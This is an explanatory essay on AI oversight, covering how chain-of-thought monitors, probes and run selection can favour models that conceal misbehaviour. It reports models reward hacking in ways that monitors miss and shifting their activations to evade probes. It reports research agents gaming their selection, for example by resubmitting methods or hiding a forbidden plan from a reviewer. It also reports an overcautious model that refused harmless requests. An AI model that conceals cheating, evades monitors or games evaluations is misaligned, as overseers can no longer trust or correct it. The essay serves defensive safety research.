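The safety of choosing between training runs depends heavily on how often training produces models that hide their misbehaviour. Suppose one run in a million would produce a model that cheats while writing innocent-looking reasoning. A developer who keeps one of 20 independent runs then has at most a 20 in a million chance of ending up with such a model, whatever rule they use to choose. If one run in ten would produce such a model, there is an 88% chance that the 20 runs include at least one, and a developer who picks the run with the cleanest monitor or probe readings may well choose it.

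Feedback that guides the next attempt is more powerful. After 20 rounds of pass or fail, a developer could have arrived at any of 2²⁰ recipes, or just over a million. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this kind of count to prove limits on how badly repeated testing can mislead. Suppose that for any analysis fixed in advance, the chance of a misleading result on a randomly drawn test set is at most β. An analyst who chooses the analysis after receiving *k* bits of feedback from the same test set then gets a misleading result with a chance of at most

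2ᵏ β

When β is one in a million, the guarantee is strong after 5 bits (32 in a million) and worthless after 20.

The number of failures matters more than the number of tests. Dwork and colleagues describe a procedure that stops answering after a fixed number of failures. If at most two of 20 validations may fail, there are only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible sequences of passes and failures. That is about 7.7 bits of information, compared with 20 bits if any number could fail. The analyst learns very little about the test from a long series of passes, and so has little to exploit.

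These counts assume that the developer sees only the verdicts. A developer who reads the flagged reasoning learns which thoughts set off the monitor and can change the training recipe in response. That may be the best way to find the cause of the misbehaviour, but it means the number of tests no longer sets a useful limit.

### Evidence from reused test sets

Machine learning researchers have faced a version of this problem for decades. They train a model on one set of examples and measure it on another, called a test set or holdout. They then adjust the model and measure it again on the same test set, sometimes thousands of times. In principle, this should gradually produce models that do better on those test examples without being better in general.

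Dwork and colleagues show how much reusing a holdout set can inflate scores. They generated data in which 10,000 attributes had no relation to the label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose weak correlations with the label agreed in the training set and the holdout, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. The analyst had checked thousands of attributes against the holdout, which gave it far more feedback than a handful of verdicts would.

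In practice, reusing test sets has done surprisingly little damage. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that had been reused intensively for nearly ten years. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11–14% on the new ImageNet ones, which they attribute mainly to the new images being slightly harder. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old tests corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had merely learned the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning.

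On Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, contestants see their score on a public part of the test set throughout a competition, while a private part determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, one of which had over 35,000 submissions. The public scores usually predicted the private ones well, and even among the best submissions the two typically differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy.

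Part of the explanation may be that candidate models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers of the time made highly similar predictions, which keeps a test set useful for longer. When models make the same mistakes, their scores differ less by chance, so a researcher who picks the highest scorer is less likely to pick one that was just lucky on that test set.

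Small gains from selection can still change a conclusion. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) tests programs that detect anomalous graphs, or networks of connected points. Four detectors scored between 57.1 and 59.1 on one type of anomaly, below the threshold of 60, and so counted as blind to it. When the researchers used the test labels to pick each detector's best checkpoint, the scores rose to between 60.0 and 61.8, and the four no longer counted as blind. They cleared the threshold by at most 1.8 points, less than the 3.64 points that choosing and reporting on the same data added in another of the study's comparisons.

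### Why a monitor is not an ordinary test set

Experience with test sets is good evidence that a few rounds of selection need not ruin a measurement, but that evidence applies only partly to monitors and probes.

The theory deals with chance errors, which occur when a model happens to suit a random test set better than the whole population. More examples reduce these errors, but they don't help with a blind spot that every test shares, and the formula 2ᵏ β doesn't account for one. A monitor that cannot recognize a certain kind of cheat will miss it however many episodes it checks, so a developer who keeps the runs with the fewest flags will favour models that cheat in that way.

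The labels differ too. People had labeled the photographs in ImageNet, and Kaggle held private answers for each competition, so researchers could discover that test-set reuse had done little harm. Nobody has comparable labels for whether frontier models are aligned, so a developer whose monitor had failed through selection might never find out.

The Kaggle competitions in which public and private scores diverged were exceptions. One had only 90 public test examples, another drew its roughly 4,000 examples from just seven people, and in a third the public and private test data were not comparable samples. Safety evaluations can have similar weaknesses. A thousand episodes built from seven scenarios may provide little more independent evidence than seven episodes, and the scenarios may not resemble the work a released model does.

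The incentives also differ. A Kaggle contestant gains nothing by inflating the public score, since the private score decides the prize. An AI developer that must pass an alignment evaluation before release is judged on the test it can see, much as Texas schools were.

Language models can recognize some tests and learn about monitors from text, so a model may behave differently during an evaluation than it does elsewhere. If candidates vary in how well they recognize tests, selecting on test results will favour those that recognize the tests and behave better because they are being tested.

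### Recipes that fail together

The forum argument assumes that each recipe has an independent 10% chance of working. A commenter objected that there is a decent chance that alignment is easy and many ideas will work, and a decent chance that it is hard and practically none will. The argument's author agreed that testing helps only if some ideas work and others don't.

Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of recipes work or that none do, so the average is still 10%. If the first model a developer trains passes, it has the same 50% chance of being aligned as before. But a developer who keeps training models until one passes will eventually get a pass even if no recipe works. Across many such developers, only 35% of the accepted models are aligned. If ten models fail before one passes, the chance that this one is aligned is only 19%, because so many failures make it more likely that no recipe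 works.

A pass is therefore weaker evidence when it follows many failures. Someone who sees only the final model's good result cannot correct for those failures. The same problem arises with chain-of-thought readings if all of a developer's recipes share data that teaches models to write harmless-looking reasoning.

Selection works less well when tests are weaker or fewer recipes work. If 1% of recipes work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Using several tests can help if their errors are independent. If 10% of recipes work, as in the original example, and two independent tests are each 90% accurate, 90% of the models that pass both are aligned, although only 9% of all runs pass both. If both tests miss the same problems, the second adds little.

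### When training on the test is better

A reply to the forum argument rejects the idea that developers should always keep a good test out of training. Whatever the developer does, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model that passes is aligned:

odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Both training and selection affect the chance that the developer ends up with an aligned model. In the original example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before testing, and passing the test raises them ninefold to even. Suppose that training on the test makes every model pass, so the test no longer separates aligned models from misaligned ones, but also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The developer then does better by training on the test, because the model it keeps has a 60% chance of being aligned instead of 50%.

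This could happen if a test is hard to fake early in training and a model's values tend to persist once they form. Early pressure might then push a still simple model towards good behaviour that survives later training. The reply also points out that organizations can afford to discard only a limited number of expensive runs. In the original example, a developer needs between five and six runs on average to get one pass. If it can afford only one run, increasing the share of aligned models matters more than preserving the test, because it couldn't pay to retrain after a failure.

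The reply is mathematically correct that training could beat the even odds that selection gives. But this is hard to use in practice, because the developer in the example needs to know whether training on the test produced 60% aligned models or 10%, and every model passes the test either way. The reply suggests using good tests on runs the developer never intends to release, to learn which training methods work, and then using the best one. This leaves less room for wishful thinking when choosing between finished models, though the chosen method still reflects whatever the tests failed to detect.

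### Selection over generations

Unlike a discarded run, a kept run often affects the next run's weights. Its recipe becomes the starting point for the next run, and its outputs may become training data. The effects of selection can then accumulate over successive runs, as in animal breeding.

Breeders predict how much a trait will change in one generation by taking the difference between the chosen parents and the average and multiplying it by the trait's heritability, the proportion of that difference that offspring inherit. The best of 20 candidates exceeds the average by about 1.9 standard deviations. If each new generation of models inherited 30% of that difference, the average reading would improve by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, and by almost 3 after five. The 30% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how strongly successive models inherit frank or guarded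 reasoning. The calculation also assumes that each generation varies as much as the last.

No single decision needs to be large or ill-intended, as with the repeated repairs that Korbak and colleagues warn about. A team might prefer the run with fewer alarming thoughts, reuse its data because the run went well, and do the same a few months later. Each choice conveys only a few bits of information, and the developer may not record the choices as a series.

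### Good news and good information

As with GPT-6 Astra, a lower flag rate may mean that a model misbehaves less or that it reveals less. If *c* is the share of episodes in which it cheats and *r* the share of those cheats that the monitor flags, then, leaving out false alarms, the flag rate is

F = c × r

Suppose one run cheats in 10% of episodes and the monitor flags 90% of these cheats, while another cheats in 12% and the monitor flags half. The monitor then flags 9% of episodes in the first run and 6% in the second. A developer who keeps the run with fewer flags selects the model that cheats more often, and the monitor misses six times as many of its cheats (6% of episodes instead of 1%).

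Choosing runs with low flag rates mostly changes whichever varies more between candidates, how much the models misbehave or how much of it they reveal. If the two vary independently and by similar proportions, about half of the drop in the flag rate will come from models revealing less. Run selection is fairly safe when training recipes differ a great deal in how much misbehaviour they produce and very little in how much of it their models reveal. Developers have little reason to assume this, because in experiments, a model's knowledge of a monitor, the length of its reasoning and its training data all changed what monitors could detect.

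Korbak and colleagues advise developers to return to an earlier checkpoint when monitorability falls, which targets *r*. In the example, a developer following this advice would keep the first run, which produces more flags. The developer keeps that model because its reasoning is informative, even though it may reveal misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues also ask developers to weigh monitorability alongside the performance of their monitors and their best estimates of how often the model misbehaves. They give the example of a developer who considers an architecture without readable reasoning and explains in the system card why it did or did not go ahead.

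To choose runs by *r*, a developer needs episodes in which it knows the model cheated. Otherwise, it cannot tell a model that behaves well from one that says little. OpenAI's monitorability tests provide such episodes. Overusing them could make models frank only in situations like the tests, but that would be less dangerous than selecting models that keep quiet.

### What has been tested

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of using chain-of-thought monitors or probes to choose which training runs to keep. Such an experiment would require completing many runs, choosing among them with one detector, and separately counting what that detector missed. The experiments on penalties and probe losses changed the training within a run. Cundy and Gleave varied their lie detector's accuracy, but they used every version to help label the training data.

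No system card seems to describe a developer discarding a run or choosing a checkpoint because of a chain-of-thought or probe reading. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but it is unclear whether readings of the model's reasoning contributed to it. Developers may make such choices often and consider them too routine to report.

The closest evidence comes from automated research, in which AI agents design training methods and keep those that score well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) selected methods using one group of behavioural tests and checked the selected methods with others. These tests did not involve reading activations or checking for incriminating reasoning, so the study is more about selection in general than about withholding monitors and probes from training.

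### Automated researchers

Agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model with it for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It then read the other agents' results and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. A typical search scored around 150 methods and cost roughly $4 per agent per hour.

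That is far more selection than people usually apply. Choosing the best of 150 conveys up to 7.2 bits of information, and the agents also learned from every numerical score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of so many noisy results will look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods received scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would on average be more than 5 points above that method's true value.

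The agents never saw the test examples, and the operating system blocked their access to one further benchmark, which the researchers used to choose among the leading methods. The researchers then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool in which one model draws another into simulated situations over several turns and a judge rates the second model's behaviour. No selection in this part of the study had used the Petri results.

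The held-out tests largely confirmed that the fixes worked. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Tests with Petri also showed improvements for almost every failure and conversation length, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing results and had no chance to revise.

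Success depended on using several different benchmarks. When a team working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) tried to improve only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related held-out benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). In a larger test with jailbreaks, three teams each optimized for a different benchmark and trained 453 methods in total. Each team improved its own benchmark, but its best method produced almost no average gain on the others.

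Higher scores also stopped bringing clear benefits well before the search ended. Chen and colleagues took methods from different positions on the leaderboard and ran 100 Petri audits on each, where lower ratings mean safer behavior.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
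| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Mid-ranked methods improved safety in Petri's ratings nearly as much as the winners did, so the long search for the last few benchmark points added little that Petri could detect. The worst method for deception was less safe than no training at all, although its benchmark score had improved. With only four methods for each failure, the researchers cannot tell whether the benefits stopped or grew more slowly. In another single run, agents that had to propose unusual methods got a better benchmark score on sycophancy but a worse Petri rating.

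The agents' candidates were also very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. This similarity may slow overfitting to a benchmark, as it did with image classifiers, but it makes a shared blind spot more likely to affect the whole search.

In longer runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents selected directly on Petri ratings for ten kinds of behaviour at once. On the smaller model, the researchers rejected the submission with the highest combined safety score because it refused too many harmless requests. It scored 48.0, more than double the 21.6 of the best accepted submission. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed for this reason. Selection on safety ratings alone would have picked an overcautious model, and the researchers avoided this only because they had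 foreseen that a model could score well by refusing too much.

They also rejected models that showed more awareness of being tested than the original. The judge looked for signs of this awareness in the conversation and gave the worst rating to a model that announced the test unprompted and explained how it knew. Like the thresholds OpenAI recommends, this precaution can let through models that notice a test but don't say so, because it selects for a low flag rate, F, without separately checking how frank the models are.

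The experiment most relevant to frontier developers was the least well confirmed. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. But the final score came from Petri, which had also guided the search, so this result lacks the independent check that the smaller experiments had. Chen and colleagues have not tested whether any of the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

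Their first published version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. That limit matters for monitoring because a search can improve only what its tests measure, and no established benchmark covers the rare admissions of bad goals that worried Redwood Research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks that are hard to supervise, automated research could produce a convincing case for a model's safety that contains critical errors nobody notices, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

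The agents sometimes tried to exploit the selection process. A monitor read their work afterwards, including their chains of thought, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, and one of these reached the top three on its leaderboard. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer, but none of these methods reached the top three. The researchers excluded all the methods they caught. They note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might cherry-pick runs, overfit the held-out data or tamper with the scores.

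## How to act on a bad reading and keep the signal informative

A warning is useless if nobody is allowed to act on it. But when a developer finds a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought, almost anything they do about it lets that reading influence training, directly or indirectly.

The possible responses differ in how much they encourage concealment, and they can be compared by their effect on cheats that the monitor would have missed. Locking the test files blocks a cheat whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning. A penalty on flagged reasoning discourages only the cheats that the model mentions, which makes hidden cheats relatively more rewarding.

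### Repairing the environment or starting again

*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* describes three ways to make a training environment harder to exploit. A developer can improve the reward, limit what the model can do (for instance, by not letting it edit tests), or change the mix of tasks.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that changing the mix of tasks can reduce cheating even without a monitor. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that it could appear to solve by rewriting the function that runs the tests. The model wrote no chain of thought, so their monitors read its output or its activations. On hard problems, the model could initially solve about 20%, and all ten unmonitored runs learned to cheat. With easier problems mixed in, it could initially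 solve 49%, and six runs in ten learned to cheat, on average about 70 steps later. This is probably because training had more honest solutions to reinforce.

If developers use a monitor's readings to choose which loopholes to repair, the repairs still somewhat favour concealment, as Korbak and colleagues warned. One suggestion on the list is to make high-quality evaluation of reward hacking cheaper, which would help developers find patches that generalize. If they apply a patch to every environment with the same flaw, they also close the loophole where the model was using it silently.

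Discarding the run does not teach the next model to evade the test, but it helps only if some runs turn out well. A developer who changed only the random seed would have discarded all ten runs on Wong and colleagues' hard problems, while four of the ten runs on the easier mix would have been worth keeping.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint costs less, but the environment still rewards the cheat, so the model will probably find it again. A more careful developer also fixes the environments. They track a probe for reward hacking, stop training when its score rises, and look for tasks that the model has suddenly begun to solve. After finding the trick in the model's actions, they block it in every environment and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the rise. This never rewards the model for a low probe score. However, a trick that doesn't raise the score won't stop the run, so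 over many rounds the tricks that survive will tend to be those the probe misses.

Expensive responses also require evidence that convinces people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a suspicious probe reading alone is unlikely to persuade a company to withdraw a model. The reading is more useful for guiding a search for an input on which the model visibly misbehaves. That search needs limits, because with enough effort a developer might make any model look misaligned.

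### Teaching a general principle

A developer can also treat a flagged episode as an example of a broader fault. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality and extract principles from it. The developer then teaches those principles to the model being trained, using a method such as deliberative alignment. If that model learns to follow the user's intent, it should also stop cheating in ways that no monitor has caught.

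The case for this is mostly intuitive so far. The essay's author thinks it is less likely than a penalty to produce concealment, but concedes that the existing way of generating training examples may not suit every kind of misbehaviour. A discussion under the list of interventions adds that a long reinforcement learning run may erase the lesson. Teaching it near the end of training might help.

A commenter on the essay had seen o3 checkpoints from before its safety training and reported that their reasoning lacked the released model's extreme repetition of odd words. The commenter accepted that this doesn't prove that fine-tuning on reasoning must harm legibility. Still, the report suggests that a developer who teaches principles this way should compare the model's reasoning before and after.

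### Filtering the episodes

During reinforcement learning, discarding flagged episodes can have much the same results as penalizing them, though it seems gentler. Ward, Hu and colleagues demonstrate this with six toy environments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). In one, a small model answers simple questions, and a flawed reward gives it extra credit for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". When the researchers penalize flagged answers, the model learns to write "indeed" every time. Across the six environments, models trained with either method still cheated, almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect.

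Wong and colleagues found that a penalty based on a probe made the model's activations shift to evade the probe, but filtering out the episodes that the probe flagged did not. With filtering, the model still learned to cheat by writing things that the probe had misjudged from the start. When language models were the judges, filtering brought no benefit.

Filtering a fixed set of examples before fine-tuning gives the model no chance to respond with new kinds of cheat that the filter misses, so success depends on how much the filter catches. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed every cheating example from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and then ran the usual reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed below 20% and the model's honest performance held up. This required an oracle, a perfect way to recognize cheats, but the oracle was needed only once, on a fixed dataset.

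Ward and colleagues compared perfect and partial filters on multi-step coding tasks, starting from training examples half of which contained cheating. The perfect filter removed all the examples with cheating, while the partial one removed only a fifth of them, so about 44% of the remaining examples still contained cheating. The model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on less than about 5% of 99 new tasks, and the model trained on partially filtered data cheated more often. When the prompt told it to cheat, even the model trained on perfectly filtered data did so on about 30% of the tasks, as did the untrained model. The researchers trained each model only once.

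An Anthropic result is less encouraging. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to hack its rewards, removed the hacks from its episodes, and trained another model on what was left. The second model still hacked and was misaligned. One possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from the model that wrote its training data, even when the data shows no sign of them. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* says this is a particular risk when both models share the same base. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model learned from examples written by frontier models. That difference may have limited the effect, but a developer that trains each model on its predecessor's outputs can't count on having it.

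### Penalizing the trace

Penalizing flagged reasoning or output gives the model the most direct reason to conceal its cheating. Evidence for this comes from OpenAI's original experiment and, more recently, from monitors that read only the output. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could alter its own test. The monitor could detect one of the three possible cheats. When penalized, the model stopped using that cheat entirely but used another in about 26% of its attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who had only this monitor might have concluded that the model was honest.

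Penalties did keep cheating below 20% in *Countdown-Code*, while honest performance continued to improve. But the researchers could see the true reward or whether each attempt was a cheat, so the penalties had no systematic blind spot for the model to exploit.

Wong and colleagues isolated the role of blind spots by simulating monitors whose mistakes were random. In their environment, passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. Suppose a flag costs 3 points and the monitor is right 90% of the time. On average, a cheat then earns

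3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

and an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty gets more reward, and the model can't improve on 0.8 by cheating differently because the misses follow no pattern. These simulated monitors, including one that was right only 70% of the time, did as well as or better than real probes and judges of equal or higher initial accuracy. The real monitors had weaknesses that the model could learn. When a language model judged the output, for instance, the share of cheats followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%.

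The study also qualifies Taufeeque and colleagues' finding that a penalty in the reward changed the model's wording but did not itself encourage it to disguise its activations. In Wong and colleagues' runs, an ordinary penalty was enough to produce both the changed wording and the disguised activations. The model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become dominant.

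A stronger penalty suppressed more cheating but also led to more evasion. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs collapsed, with the model giving only wrong answers while it learned to lower its probe score.

### Acting on a flag without hiding the fault

Ward and colleagues' own method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to the model. Episodes that the monitor flags update only one set, and all other episodes update both. After training, the researchers delete the set that the flagged episodes updated.

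On the arithmetic puzzles, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion. Afterwards, it hardly cheated in any way, and its solve rate in a version where cheating was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. The monitor had not affected the reward, so training had not pushed the model to switch to cheats that the monitor missed.

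GRAFT still breaks the withholding rule under the weak test, because changing a flag would change an update. It also removes undetected cheats only if they have enough in common with detected ones for the deleted neurons to account for both. The researchers chose settings where penalties fail and used simple monitors with known blind spots, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice in practice.

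The list of interventions proposes another approach, "Add, don't replace". Suppose a monitor flags 5% of a model's actions. The developer leaves those actions alone and trains the model to make a second attempt after each flag, using the monitor to score only that attempt. The monitor should still flag 5% of first attempts. If the rate falls, the training has affected first attempts too, and the developer can intervene. The second attempts may only look clean, because the model is trained against the monitor on them, but the developer can still use the first attempts to see how often the model goes wrong.

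### Training on some detectors and checking with others

If a developer trains on one detector, it needs another to check the result. Kokotajlo, commenting on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, saw no strong principle against training on the chain of thought as such. But he thought it essential to keep *some* test and never train on it or anything remotely similar, and he considered the chain of thought the best candidate for that test.

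The words "remotely similar" matter because a second detector helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 cheats, and the developer trains against A until the model uses only the kinds of cheat that A misses. B's usefulness then depends on its recall for those cheats:

P(B misses | A misses) = P(both miss) / P(A misses)

If their mistakes are independent, B misses 10 of the 100 cheats that A missed. If their mistakes are strongly correlated, B might miss 70 of those 100 and only 30 of the other 900.

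| | Independent mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats B catches before training | 90% | 90% |
| Cheats both detectors miss | 10 in 1,000 | 70 in 1,000 |
| Cheats B catches after training against A | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that B misses three cheats in a row after training | 0.1% | 34% |

The two versions of B get the same score on an ordinary accuracy test. To tell them apart, the developer has to measure B on cheats that A misses, which requires another way to find them. Even this could be too optimistic, because the example assumes that training only selects among existing kinds of cheat, and a model may also invent new ones.

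In a proposed experiment, researchers would start with several methods of detecting misalignment and a benchmark for testing them. They would train a model against one method, then measure how much less often the model misbehaves and how much worse each of the other methods becomes at catching the remaining misbehaviour. Repeating this with each method in turn would show which ones a developer could safely use together.

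Wong and colleagues trained a model against a judge based on Qwen3 235B, then had three other language models judge the same outputs. The original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of the other three, which had played no part in training, fell by 30–34%. Models from different companies therefore shared most of the weakness, at least when they read the same text with the same prompt. The researchers caution that the judges or the prompt may have been too weak.

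Detectors of different kinds may be less likely to fail together than detectors of the same kind. In the open-model reproduction of OpenAI's result, probes kept working after a model had learned to deceive a monitor that read its reasoning. This gives some support to Nanda's reply to Schoen that breaking one tool doesn't necessarily break the others. But the evidence covers only a few pairs of detectors, and nobody has shown that the same holds for frontier models.

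Another commenter on the essay thought that giving up any independent check should be a desperate emergency measure. The essay's author agreed that such checks are good to have, but thought it might be worth accepting a check more closely correlated with training if that allowed much more training against bad behaviour.

### Procedural safeguards

Rules about who sees a reading, and when, can limit feedback that no technical method removes.

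| Safeguard | Feedback it blocks | Feedback it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds fixed beforehand | Excusing a bad reading after seeing it | Adjusting a model until it just clears the threshold |
| A limit on the number of looks | Passing by luck after many attempts | Blind spots that every look shares, and whatever staff learn from each flagged episode |
| Detectors held outside the training team | Tuning a model to the details of a detector | Learning from a series of verdicts |
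| Automated scans of graders | Accidental rewards for reasoning | Spillover from outputs, training on earlier models' text, and choices between runs |
| Outside evaluators | Selective reporting by the developer | Selection before the evaluators arrive, and evidence they never receive |

OpenAI recommends blocking thresholds for models that recognize tests. Beren Millidge, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, goes further and proposes that developers keep a reserve of interpretability tools they never train against, and abort the whole process if any of them gives a warning. Redwood Research suggests that a reading could trigger commitments made in advance, perhaps even a binding contract. This would partly solve the problem that few people will accept an expensive response because of a probe reading, since they would have agreed to it before they knew the cost.

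Millidge also compares repeated attempts to pass a test with the statistical problem of multiple comparisons. If a misaligned model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a developer tests 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of attempts, so each model would need a test that it has only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. The overall chance is then just under 5%. Millidge suggests a looser version, in which models that have been through more rounds of fine-tuning receive proportionally more scrutiny. Dwork and colleagues' limit on the number of failures has a similar purpose.

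Kaggle's private test sets are a useful precedent for detectors held outside the training team. The outside group could keep its prompts, probes and flagged episodes to itself and return only a pass or a failure. But engineers who received only a failure would not learn what to repair.

OpenAI already uses automated scans. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the models whose reasoning had reached a grader: GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 Instant, two mini models, and earlier Instant models back to GPT-5.1. The later GPT-5.5 was not affected. A policy against grading reasoning had therefore failed across several releases before a scan revealed it, which is a strong argument for checking every run automatically. Redwood Research nevertheless warns activists and company staff not to focus too much on the grading of reasoning, because preventing it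 may not be enough to keep reasoning monitorable.

Redwood's review of that incident is an example of outside evaluation. Redwood also cites METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Redwood wants companies to make it a policy to have outsiders judge whether the evidence supports the company's claims about risk.

### The case for looking often

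Checking monitors and probes less often has a serious drawback, because it delays the correction of real faults. Suppose a model starts cheating after 10,000 of 100,000 training updates. A developer who checks every 1,000 updates loses at most 1,000 updates of work, while one who checks only at the end loses 90,000, and by then the model has practised cheating for most of its training.

Wong and colleagues' runs suggest that checking late can also be worse for the signal itself. Activations shifted to evade the probe only after cheating had become common, so a developer who noticed the cheating early and stopped training could have avoided that shift. Testing only the final model would not have shown that the cheating came first. Frequent checks also let researchers judge whether a repair worked by testing whether they can still catch the same fault afterwards.

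Limiting how often developers check a detector makes sense for only some detectors. A developer could run one monitor continuously, use it to find and fix faults, and accept that its readings will gradually become less informative. It could save another detector, with different weaknesses, for a few decisions such as whether to release a model. An immediate danger, such as an agent breaking out of its sandbox, would justify using any detector right away.

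A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* worried that developers would put increasing pressure on the chain of thought to fix ordinary product problems, and so lose the evidence they would need if a model were scheming. Keeping a detector in reserve, even when it could help fix ordinary faults, avoids that loss, but the developer will find out late about any fault that only the reserved detector can catch.
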